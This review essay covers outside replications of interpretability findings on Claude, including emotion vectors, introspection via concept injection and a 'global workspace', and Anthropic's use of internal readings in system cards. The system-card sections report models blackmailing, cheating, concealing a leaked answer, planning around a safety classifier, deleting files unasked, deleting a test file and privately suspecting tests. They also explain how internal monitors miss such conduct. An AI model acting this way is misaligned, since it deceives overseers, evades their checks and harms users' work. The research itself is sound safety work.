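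A more serious problem is that the peaks come from different layers. Picking the best of 31 or 40 layers also inflates the weak correlations most, so those near 0.2 might be little more than chance. Sofroniew and colleagues used a layer two-thirds of the way through, which would be layer 21 in Apertus and layer 28 in Gemma. At those layers, the effect of the stories on arousal is only 0.11. One layer later in Apertus, the order reverses, with 0.16 on Apertus stories and 0.06 on Gemma stories. The stories clearly matter for arousal, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the layer chosen.

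In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlations for valence peak at layers 13 and 16, then fall to 0.02 on Apertus stories and 0.10 on Gemma stories by layer 28. If van der Ben and colleagues had followed Anthropic's rule for choosing a layer, they would have reported that valence failed to replicate in one of their two models. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed little in the layers where the correlations fell, so the model may still represent valence there along some other component.

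### Layers and numerical precision

Hollowell's later study shows that a difference of one layer can change the results. It covers three sizes of Gemma 2, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. Valence correlations were steady, between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six models, while arousal correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.67 and seemed to improve with size. Two-thirds of the way through the smallest model's 26 layers is 17.33, which falls between two layers. Moving from layer 17 to layer 18 raised the base version's arousal correlation from 0.50 to 0.66, almost erasing the difference between the smallest and largest base models.

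The tuned version of Gemma 2 27B had a valence correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the base version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also tuned, so tuning might account for part of the gap between the base version's 0.72 and Claude's 0.81. The increase from tuning was smaller than the minimum Hollowell had set in advance for a meaningful change, but the valence correlation also rose with tuning at the other two sizes.

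Jeong found much larger effects from numerical precision. Researchers sometimes store a model's weights as 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers to save memory. Jeong repeated an earlier experiment, changing only the precision, and compared the resulting arrangements of 20 emotions. They correlated at only 0.53 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 in Mistral 7B. These results and the near-zero correlations that Jeong got by varying other implementation choices would make any rebuild from an incomplete description look hopeless.

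Hollowell's results suggest that the emotion study's method is less sensitive to numerical precision than Jeong's test implies. In Jeong's test, the model wrote a text for each prompt and the researcher took the activation halfway through it, so a change in precision could change the words as well as the activations. The test ran five prompts per emotion ten times each, with a setting that normally returns the same text every time, so the 50 texts may have included only five different ones. Hollowell kept the stories fixed and compared 16-bit with 32-bit calculations. The resulting vectors were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.9998. This comparison didn't test 8-bit weights, but it suggests that averaging over many fixed stories protects against small numerical differences.

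### Steering in the opposite direction

Hollowell and van der Ben et al. left out steering, so only Hong's rebuild tested whether emotion vectors change a model's choices. Hong's observational results mostly agreed with the original study's. In 9 of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, such as the death of a pet, the vector for that emotion was the most active of the 12 vectors. Of the 171 emotion vectors, 139 correlated at least modestly with Llama's preferences among the 64 activities.

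Hollowell had tried a similar test with 12 scenarios on Gemma, and the intended vector was not the most active in any of them. The vectors had different baseline levels, and adjusting for this greatly improved the results. Hollowell doesn't count the improvement, because the adjustment came after the first test failed. The test also used a base model and measured it at a point in the prompt where Claude's results were weaker, so the failure is only mild evidence against the original emotion study.

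The correlation was 0.85 in Claude but −0.96 when Hong steered Llama. Vectors linked to the activities Llama preferred lowered the average rating of the steered activities, and only 3 of 35 emotions moved the ratings in the expected direction. The shifts were also much smaller than in Claude, where ratings changed by hundreds of points. In Llama, "content" lowered the average rating by 4.6 points and "hostile" raised it by 0.7. A correlation can be close to −1 even when every effect is very small, so −0.96 doesn't mean the effect was stronger than in Claude.

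Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's ratings of harmful activities. Steering with a positive emotion raised its ratings of helpful activities but lowered those of harmful and unpleasant ones by more, so the average fell. Hong cites an earlier run on the same model with fewer types of activity, where steering with "grateful" raised the average by 0.5 points. The same emotion lowered the average by 4.5 points in the full run, which added the misaligned and unsafe activities. The vectors from the two runs were 95% similar, so a change in the stories is unlikely to be the main cause.

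This is a reasonable explanation for the change between Hong's two runs, but it doesn't explain why the results differed from Claude's. Anthropic used the same eight types of activity and got the opposite result. Hong steered one layer, while the original description refers to "the same middle layers", which could mean several. Hong also had to guess which tokens to steer and how to calculate the ratings. The model, one of these choices, or both could have caused the reversal, and no dataset would be enough to tell which without the original code.

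Hong reports that 9 of 11 criteria passed, but the report's table shows 10 passes and one failure. The steering correlation counts as a pass because the criterion ignored whether it was positive or negative. If a reversed effect counted as a failure, as it probably should for a claim about what emotions do, the total would be nine. Hong also calls some measurements cosine similarities, but they range from −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. They may be dot products, in which case the ranking of emotions within each scenario would still hold if the vectors had equal length.

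### Which claims have outside support?

The evidence is strongest for the arrangement of the vectors and weakest for their effects on behavior.

| Original claim about Claude | Evidence from open models | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Valence is the main axis | Correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 in eight models, though only in the earlier layers of Gemma-4-E4B | Supported as a general finding |
| Emotions form intuitive families | Similar families in Gemma 2, with soft boundaries | Supported in one model family |
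| Arousal is the second axis | Correlations from 0.17 to 0.67 | Depends on the stories, the layer and the list of emotions |
| Vectors respond to implied emotions | 9 of 12 scenarios in Llama, none in base Gemma 2 before adjustment | Mixed |
| Vectors predict preferences | 139 of 171 emotions in Llama | Supported in one model |
| Steering with positive emotions raises preferences | The opposite on average in Llama | Not supported outside Claude |
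| "Desperate" increases blackmail and cheating | No test in these rebuilds | Untested outside Anthropic |

Most of the evidence for even the supported claims comes from stories that models wrote from much the same prompt. Human-written texts would be a better check. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models from 7,417 human-written texts in the public GoEmotions dataset. They then removed these directions while the models classified tweets as positive or negative, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random directions that changed the activations by the same amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra loss was about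 0.6 points in both models and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

This is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation with human ratings, and it doesn't depend on model-written stories. But the task is sentiment classification, where one would expect emotion directions to matter, and the effects are still small. It provides little evidence on whether desperation leads a model to blackmail someone.

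Finding Claude's arrangement of emotions in other models is very weak evidence that the "desperate" vector would have the same effect on them, because two models can share an arrangement and still act differently. Jeong compared two small models whose emotion vectors were arranged in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.81. When a user kept insisting that a correct answer was wrong, Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned the answer in 80% of scenarios, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in 20%.

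Outsiders could run the blackmail and coding tests on an open model that sometimes misbehaves, steering it with emotion vectors and with random vectors of the same size. If the "desperate" vector had a specific effect in that model, the general claim would become much more plausible. Verifying the result for Claude would still depend on Anthropic, because the blackmail experiment used an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released version rarely blackmails, and even an auditor with full access to its activations would be testing a different model.

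## Do findings about introspection and a global workspace hold on open models?

Two other well-known findings about Claude also come from models that outsiders can't examine. One is that Claude can sometimes notice when a researcher has tampered with its activations. The other is that Claude keeps the concepts it is reasoning with in a small shared "workspace". Outsiders could reproduce both methods on open models, and unreleased texts are hardly an obstacle because the methods need only a list of words or a few pages of ordinary text.

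### Putting a thought into a model

A model that describes its own inner states may be making them up, since its training text is full of people describing theirs. To check such a description, a researcher has to know the right answer in advance. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solves this by creating the state. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

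v = h(this word) − average of h(other words)

This is a difference-of-means vector with a single short text on the positive side. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added αv to the activations at one layer while the model read the question and answered.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to report noticing an injected thought before mentioning the injected concept, name that concept correctly, and be coherent. The order matters because steering can make a model write about a concept such as dust, and a model that has just written "dust" could work out the answer from its own output.

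Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through the layers. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a model with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of giving none in 100 trials (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 20% is for the best layer and injection strength, which inflates it somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap between the success and false-alarm rates. Lindsey stresses that the model still usually fails.

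The injections didn't make Claude say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain its answers. Claude also didn't seem to say "yes" just for a chance to talk about the concept. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when Lindsey let it talk about any concept it liked after a "no".

Other results suggest that Claude partly detects the disturbance itself, whatever the concept. Random vectors, which have no known meaning, led Claude to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials when applied at a much greater strength. Concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. In both cases, the words Claude named had no discernible pattern.

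### Open models pass the test too

Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) says Lindsey's result "looked a lot like introspection". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the test can't tell introspection from something simpler. They had no access to Lindsey's model, so they ran the experiment on open ones. Like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected a fair number of injections with very few false alarms, and Gemma-3-27B largely did too. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. They point out that if the test measures introspection, Llama is substantially better at it than Claude.

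Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's trials were all either normal or steered. "Somebody changed my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are therefore true in exactly the same trials, so a high score can't show which of them the model is responding to. They added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept but nobody steers the activations.

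When offered only Lindsey's two answers, Llama and Qwen-3-32B often called these trials injections. This is weak evidence by itself, since neither answer fits very well. A person who had just read "you are obsessed with bread" might also call that an injected thought. The fairer test adds a third answer, that someone manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection. Qwen-3-32B also failed, mostly answering that nothing had happened. So Llama seems not to distinguish the two kinds of interference, while Qwen's earlier success may have depended on the wording of the question.

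Correct naming of the concept seems harder to explain as a general sense that something is off, but two separate effects could explain it. The disturbance could make the model say yes, and the vector could then supply the name, since it pushes the model towards that word anyway. Lindsey's requirement that the yes comes first doesn't rule this out. The follow-up study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) at least makes it possible to score detection and naming separately. It has different grading prompts for detection, for detection with the right name, and for naming when the model has to give an answer.

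A study of another open Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, gives some evidence that models can detect more than the presence of a disturbance. The researchers injected a concept earlier in the conversation and asked about it afterwards. The model's responses carried up to 1.35 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, about 43% of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) that perfect identification would give.

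In the same study, the model detected 0.3% of the injections with a basic prompt. When the researchers added details about how a model might access its earlier internal states, it detected 39.2%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A team that tried only the basic prompt would have reported that the model couldn't detect injections. Lindsey found a similar effect in Claude. Some older models tended to decline the exercise, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better. Detection rates therefore depend on how readily a model reports an injection as well as on its ability to detect one.

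### What shared data made possible

Singh and colleagues also examined a different kind of introspection test, in which researchers compute labels from a model's activations and ask the model to predict them from examples. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, for instance, measured how strongly a model holds to a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when its prompt gives Rome as the capital. They sorted the results into three groups and asked the model which group each case belonged to.

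A model could do this without introspecting if the groups are predictable from the text. To test this possibility, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The classifier was correct 57% and 50% of the time in two versions of the task, compared with 48% and 42% for Gemma-3-27B when it predicted its own labels.

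This comparison is slightly uneven, because the classifier could learn from up to half of a set of 900 cases, whereas the model had 30 examples in its prompt. Although it doesn't show that the model used the names in this way, it shows that a good score doesn't require access to internal states, which is enough to undermine the test. When Singh and colleagues removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the texts in a similar test by Ji-An and colleagues, the models' accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the more common label.

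Singh and colleagues thank Steinmetz Yalon and Geva for sharing their data and answering questions about their method. This criticism required the data because the classifier needs the original cases and labels. For concept injection, the word lists and prompts are enough to repeat the method on another model, but text alone would not let outsiders try the gaslight trials alongside injections in Claude.

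### Who has to show that Claude is different?

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) is the most extensive attempt to sort out these results. Shiller wrote the review for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. He reran existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. The review also examines how accurate reports relate to a model's tendency to deny having mental states, which could hide a real ability to introspect. The code and data are public.

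Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. The review doesn't rule introspection out, because the most plausible candidates are closed models that only their developers can examine properly. But since similar behavior in open models has other explanations, Shiller argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different.

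Open models may lack the ability to introspect, perhaps because they are less capable overall. Lindsey's data gives this explanation only limited support. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, did best, but performance among the other Claude models did not track capability closely. Base models showed no net ability, so something about training a model as an assistant matters, and developers differ in how they do that.

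The reply works badly here because several open models passed, though it is good when an open model fails a test. If Llama can't introspect and still passes Lindsey's test, then passing is weak evidence that Claude can. The defender would have to say that Claude and Llama get similar scores for different reasons, and only further experiments on Claude could show that.

Shiller's argument also has a weak point, because it relies on the assumption that introspection isn't likely to result from the way companies train language models. Someone who expects introspection to emerge as models improve could accept every result in the review and still think that Claude can probably introspect to some degree. But even that person should want better evidence than the original test provides, and most of that evidence can come only from Anthropic.

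In a second experiment, Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence, injected an unrelated concept such as "bread" while they read it, and asked either what they were thinking about or what the sentence said. All the models did well above chance, which makes it less likely that they mistake the injection for text. The experiment doesn't test whether they make the reverse mistake, as Llama does, and take an idea from the text for an injection.

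Anyone who can still send prompts to Opus 4.1 could run part of that test without access to its activations, because the gaslight trials consist only of text. They could check how often the model reports an injected thought after reading that it has an obsession. If it rarely does, that would be an important difference between Claude and Llama, while frequent reports would make the perfect record on ordinary control trials much weaker evidence.

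### A lens that needs very little text

The workspace finding has had an easier time with outsiders. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, relies on the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes the model to produce. To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by J, the matrix of average derivatives for that layer, and then apply the step that the model normally uses to choose its next token:

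lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each token has its own direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that can be produced by combining a few of these directions.

They claim that the J-space resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain. Claude can report what is in the J-space and bring a concept into it when asked. Claude uses these contents as steps in reasoning and for many different tasks, but most of its processing happens outside the J-space. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

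The evidence includes experiments that replaced one concept with another. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the routine task of writing in Spanish apparently didn't depend on the J-space.

Besides releasing its code, Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their responses. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages of 128 tokens, or 3,200 tokens in all. A coding agent that had the paper did most of the job well, though Nanda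 recommends checking the result.

Nanda says the lens seems to work well with 10 prompts of 128 tokens, and Anthropic found in its own tests that 10 prompts were almost as good as the original 1,000. Using fewer prompts greatly reduces computation because each prompt needs about as many backward passes as an activation has entries. In a hypothetical model whose activations have 5,000 entries, 10 prompts would take 50,000 passes and 1,000 prompts would take five million. Nanda's team also tried the lens on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour with four prompts on eight H200 processors.

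The method uses so little data that it hardly matters whether a developer publishes the exact prompts. The prompts are ordinary passages, so nobody has to decide what counts as an example of desperation or deception. Outsiders can substitute other passages and see whether the readings change. Some of the emotion vector results, by contrast, changed depending on which model wrote the stories.

### What replicated on Qwen

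Nanda reports replicating the core claims, but the individual results vary a lot.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept that the model is about to report | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Layers fall into distinct bands | Similar to Claude, but less clean |
| Finding a concept across languages, or behind a typo | Replicated |
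| Word association | Low score, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Factual questions with an unstated middle step | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Planning rhymes | Not replicated |
| Arithmetic with several steps | Not replicated |

The last three tests matter most for the claim that a model reasons with the contents of its workspace. They also cover some of the evidence Nanda found most convincing in the original paper. In Claude, for instance, the intermediate results of a calculation affected the answer at different layers, in the expected order. Nanda thinks the failures on Qwen could well come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. That is plausible, but the strongest evidence for the workspace still comes from Claude.

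The factual questions show why a successful swap can mislead. Suppose the question is about the capital of the country that makes champagne. A model might first work out "France" and then "Paris", in which case replacing France with China should change the answer to Beijing. But the representation of each capital might simply be that of its country plus a shared "capital city" direction c:

Paris = France + c, Beijing = China + c

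Then Beijing − Paris = China − France, so swapping the countries adds the same vector as swapping the capitals, and the answer would change even if the model never used the country as a step. To test whether the model does use the country, researchers can compare the two swaps at different layers. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked substantially better, as expected if the model had not yet worked out the capital. It didn't in Qwen, and Nanda suspects this is because the facts were too easy, with too many pairs like France and Paris.

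The team had to write new datasets for these tests and match them to what Qwen could do. It measured how well the lens finds a concept by taking the harmonic mean of the concept's rank in the lens's list across questions. With this measure, a few very good ranks can hide several poor ones. For example, ranks of 1, 10 and 100 on three questions would give 3/(1 + 0.1 + 0.01), or 2.7.

The lens also produced a new finding. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these tended to appear in the readings when a sentence was ambiguous, for example at the start of a poem or after a pun. When the team steered against these tokens, Qwen recognized puns and rhymes less often. The finding is preliminary, since the team chose the prompts by hand and removing the tokens' directions, instead of steering against them, had little effect. Still, it shows that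 outsiders who can run a method on their own model can use it to make new findings as well as to check the developer's results.

### What Nanda did not accept

Nanda calls the paper fantastic and finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming. But Nanda isn't convinced by every detail of the workspace's structure, some of which may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. Nanda offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace in the brain.

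Nanda is also cautious about a result that matters for safety. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's J-space during the blackmail scenario. When they removed representations of this kind, Claude behaved badly in ways it had not before. They interpret this as a sign that Claude had behaved well partly because it recognized a test.

Nanda suggests a more mundane possibility. Removing these directions also makes Claude less likely to write the corresponding words, and a model that doesn't write "this looks like a test" may then write something different. Nanda still expects some real effect, because Claude hadn't blackmailed anyone even when it didn't mention a test. A replication on Qwen can't show how large that effect is, because the claim is about why Claude behaved as it did.

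Nanda expects the lens to help auditors come up with hypotheses, though with many false positives, and to be less useful for confirming them. If the lens showed signs that a model had recognized a test without saying so, Nanda would become moderately more confident that it had, but a claim of detection requires much stronger evidence.

### Review by invitation

Inviting commentary gave outsiders some influence over experiments they couldn't run. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey in May and June 2026, while Anthropic was still revising the paper. They had objected that information enters the workspace in an all-or-nothing way in people, but that the paper didn't show this in Claude. Anthropic later found that when Claude reads something ambiguous, the early layers represent the ambiguity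 but the J-space soon settles on one reading. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition, their term for this abrupt entry, "remains to be fully demonstrated".

Nanda received an advance draft, so a replication could appear unusually quickly, alongside the original. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failures with the successes. Nanda works for a competitor and has little reason to flatter Anthropic.

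But Anthropic chose the commentators, who had no power to stop publication or insist on an experiment. Invitations also probably favor people who already find a line of research promising. Nanda says that a working memory was to be expected, so he didn't need much evidence to be convinced. Singh and colleagues didn't need an invitation, and they designed their experiment to separate Lindsey's explanation from a rival one.

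### Why the lens fared better

Outsiders reproduced the basic result of both findings, arguably more cleanly for concept injection. Llama's detections match the original pattern well, while three of the most important workspace tests failed or were ambiguous on Qwen. Even so, the workspace finding has the better reputation among those who tried to repeat it, because of what each set of researchers claims.

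Lindsey's claim is about how a model arrives at a report, but the main evidence for it is the report itself. A model that monitors its own states can give the same answer as one that reacts to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass their stricter three-way test without introspection, by learning to recognize the traces that steering leaves. A model could also fail the test because it is aware of a thought but doesn't know where the thought came from. They therefore want evidence about the mechanism as well as better tests of behavior.

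The claim that a model stores intermediate concepts in a readable form makes more specific predictions. Swapping one concept for another should produce a particular wrong answer, but only at some layers. A rival explanation, such as the shared "capital city" direction, makes different predictions, so the same experiment can test both. Gurnee and colleagues also found the same bands of layers in the arithmetic test when they estimated the concepts from average differences in activations instead of using the lens. Introspection is harder to cross-check because nobody yet has a second way to tell whether a report is genuine.

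Timing may also explain some of the difference, since critics have had about a year to work on concept injection and only five months to work on the workspace. The comparison between swapping a middle step and swapping the answer, which caused trouble on Qwen, is easy to repeat on other open models with harder questions. If swapping the middle step never does better than swapping the answer outside Claude, Anthropic will face the same demand that Shiller makes about introspection, to show that its model is different.

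## How do developers use internal readings in their safety and welfare reports?

Anthropic makes claims about its models' internal states in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses SAE features, contrastive probes, emotion vectors and a tool that turns activations into text. Anthropic offered this model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, so few outsiders could even prompt it. Anthropic's cards don't show how OpenAI or Google DeepMind use internal readings, and their practices may be quite different.

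### Searching training runs for misconduct

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the layers of a post-training snapshot of the model. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for concepts including deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and Anthropic used the pairs to pick out SAE features. It then sampled training transcripts and flagged any on which the highest activation of one of these features reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying groups.

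This is a sensible way to find transcripts worth reading, but it can't show how common misconduct is. Each feature's threshold is set so that it flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. With 50 independent features, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of ordinary transcripts would be flagged at least once. Anthropic doesn't say how many features it used or how many flags were confirmed on review. It rightly presents the results as case studies.

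In one case, an early version of the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search returned the answer anyway. The model submitted it with a wider confidence interval, writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active, but anyone reading the transcript could already see the concealment.

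The internal reading showed no worrying features active during the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an accident. That inference holds only if those features would have been active during a deliberate search.

Anthropic concludes more broadly that the model often recognizes that it is breaking rules as it does so, even when its written reasoning gives no clear sign. The feature names make this sound more certain than it is. In another episode, a safety classifier blocked a dangerous setting and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the text-producing tool described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The same caution should apply to a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral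 wrongdoing", which was active when the model emptied some files because a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them.

Anthropic did this work on several early versions of Mythos Preview and warns that they may not represent the final one. It found no clear cover-ups in the final version.

### When calm is the warning sign

Steering gave stronger evidence that some of these representations affect behavior. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more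 active before a destructive action than before a decision to stop and think.

Anthropic calls this result somewhat unexpected. In the emotion study, "calm" had reduced blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "desperate" had increased cheating. Even in Mythos Preview, representations of desperation rose as the model kept failing a task and fell once it cheated on the test. A monitor that flagged negative emotion might therefore catch the cheating but miss the deleted files.

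It can be just as hard to judge danger from SAE features. In a session where the model was searching for credentials, strongly amplifying an "unsafe and risky code" feature made it refuse to continue. Steering against the feature also stopped the search, but the model tried ordinary methods instead of refusing. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behavior before stronger amplification suppressed it. So a feature's activity may be a poor guide to risk unless a developer has tested its effect in similar situations.

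### Turning an activation into text

The text-producing tool is an activation verbalizer, one half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic reported results from it in April but left the training procedure for later work, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May. For a month, readers had the findings without a full account of the method. Anthropic had earlier called the tool an "activation oracle", which is also the name of a method by Karvonen and colleagues that trains a model on questions with known answers.

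Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an activation h inserted in place of one token, and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads z and produces an estimate ĥ(z). Training reduces

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because it outputs words. For the open-model versions, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to a smaller error earn a higher reward. Training began with Claude's summaries because plain copies of the subject model produced nonsense. After this first stage alone, the tools usually explained 30% to 40% of the variance, about half of what they reached by the end of training.

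The method is attractive for finding things that researchers didn't think to look for, because nobody has to label any activations. But the loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. The starting point and a penalty during training keep them readable, and the researchers looked for other evidence that they were true.

Some of this evidence came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers traced the model's Russian replies to faulty training data, and the descriptions mentioned Russian before the model had written any. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced the word "vodka" in the prompt, an obvious cue, with "champagne". They found the same pattern in transcripts that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

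Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description could predict the effect of steering. For a couplet that Opus 4.6 would normally end with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time the model changed its rhyme, most often to "mouse" or "house", though some endings were odd.

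Evaluation awareness is harder to corroborate because nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested. The researchers instead compared texts for which this awareness should differ. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote evaluations to be more realistic.

These comparisons don't rule out the possibility that the verbalizer, not the subject model, inferred that the artificial-looking scenarios were probably tests. The verbalizer is a capable language model and could infer this from an activation that represents such a scenario. Its descriptions would then vary with realism as the researchers found. Steering with edited descriptions, as in the rhyme experiment, would be a more direct check. Outsiders could try it on open models with the code and NLAs that Anthropic has released. Chalnev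 independently developed a closely related method at about the same time, so the basic approach doesn't depend on one company's account.

### How often did the model suspect a test?

The verbalizer supplied the most prominent internal measurement in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic applied it at the start of each reply in automated audits, in which another model plays the user and tries to elicit bad behavior. Anthropic first removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. The verbalizer's output showed no sign that the model suspected a test in 83.0% of turns, was ambiguous in 9.4%, and indicated awareness in 7.6%. The model mostly didn't mention this awareness in its own output. Counting the ambiguous turns as aware would raise the 7.6% to 17.0%.

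The choice of unit makes an even bigger difference. The model showed unspoken awareness at some point in about 29% of separate conversations and in over half of complete investigations, which can contain several conversations, though some of these investigations ended with open discussion of evaluation. Errors also accumulate over a conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of turns independently, a seven-turn conversation has about a 30% chance of at least one false flag.

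Anthropic also fitted a contrastive probe on pairs of synthetic prompts, where only one version in each pair included an explicit statement that the situation was a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. This may be because it learned to detect explicit statements about testing, which Anthropic had tried to remove from the audits.

The card presents four examples that both tools flagged, each with a probe score in the top 5%. But if one tool flags 5% of turns and an unrelated tool flags 7.6%, both will flag about 0.38% of turns by chance (0.05 × 0.076), or 38 in 10,000. Anthropic says the agreement makes it more confident about these cases, but a count of all agreements and disagreements would be much better evidence than four examples.

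The verbalizer and the SAE gave different results for a training episode in which the model deleted a test file. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for grading. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer and suspects that the SAE is too small to have learned the feature, which is plausible because SAEs often miss concepts. However, the prompt had explained how the model would earn its reward, so the descriptions may partly reflect the prompt. Anthropic didn't test whether the apparent awareness of grading affected the model's behavior.

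### What false alarms do to the figure

Suppose a verbalizer flags unspoken awareness in 6.5% of turns, which would fit with a total of 7.6% that is mostly unspoken. To estimate the true rate, readers need two error rates. The sensitivity s is the share of aware turns that the tool flags, and the false-positive rate f is the share of unaware turns that it flags. If π is the true rate, then

0.065 = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (0.065 − f)/(s − f)

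With a sensitivity of 0.8, the result depends heavily on f. These error rates are illustrative.

| False-positive rate | True rate of awareness | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 7.8% | 96% |
| 1% | 7.0% | 86% |
| 3% | 4.5% | 56% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 25% |
| 6.5% | 0% | 0% |

A less sensitive tool would raise the estimate. With f at 1% and s at 0.4, the true rate would be 14%. A flagged rate of 6.5% could therefore mean that the model suspects a test in almost no turns or in about 14% of them.

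A developer needs validation data with reliable labels to estimate both rates. Anthropic has a partial check on false positives. The verbalizer flagged seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, in 465 internal coding sessions. If the same rate held in the audits, nearly all the flags there would be correct.

But ordinary coding looks very different from an audit about blackmail or shutdown, and Anthropic acknowledges that real high-stakes situations might produce more spurious awareness. A better comparison would use real conversations with equally dramatic content. The coding sessions also can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because they contain few or no cases in which the model should suspect a test.

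### Emotion probes in the welfare assessment

Anthropic also used emotion vectors in the part of the card about Claude's possible welfare. Like those in the emotion study, these vectors were fitted on synthetic stories. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending, and took readings with the vectors just before each reply. It then subtracted the readings for plain factual questions and compared the results with those for messages from mildly distressed users.

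In most earlier models, questions about the model's own situation produced as much sadness and as little joy as a user's distress did. In Mythos Preview, these questions produced clearly less sadness than a user's distress did. This could have meant only that Mythos Preview reacted more strongly to distressed users, so Anthropic added a set of demanding tasks as a third comparison. Mythos Preview showed about as much joy on these tasks as on questions about itself, whereas other models showed more joy on the tasks. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview represents its circumstances less negatively than earlier models do.

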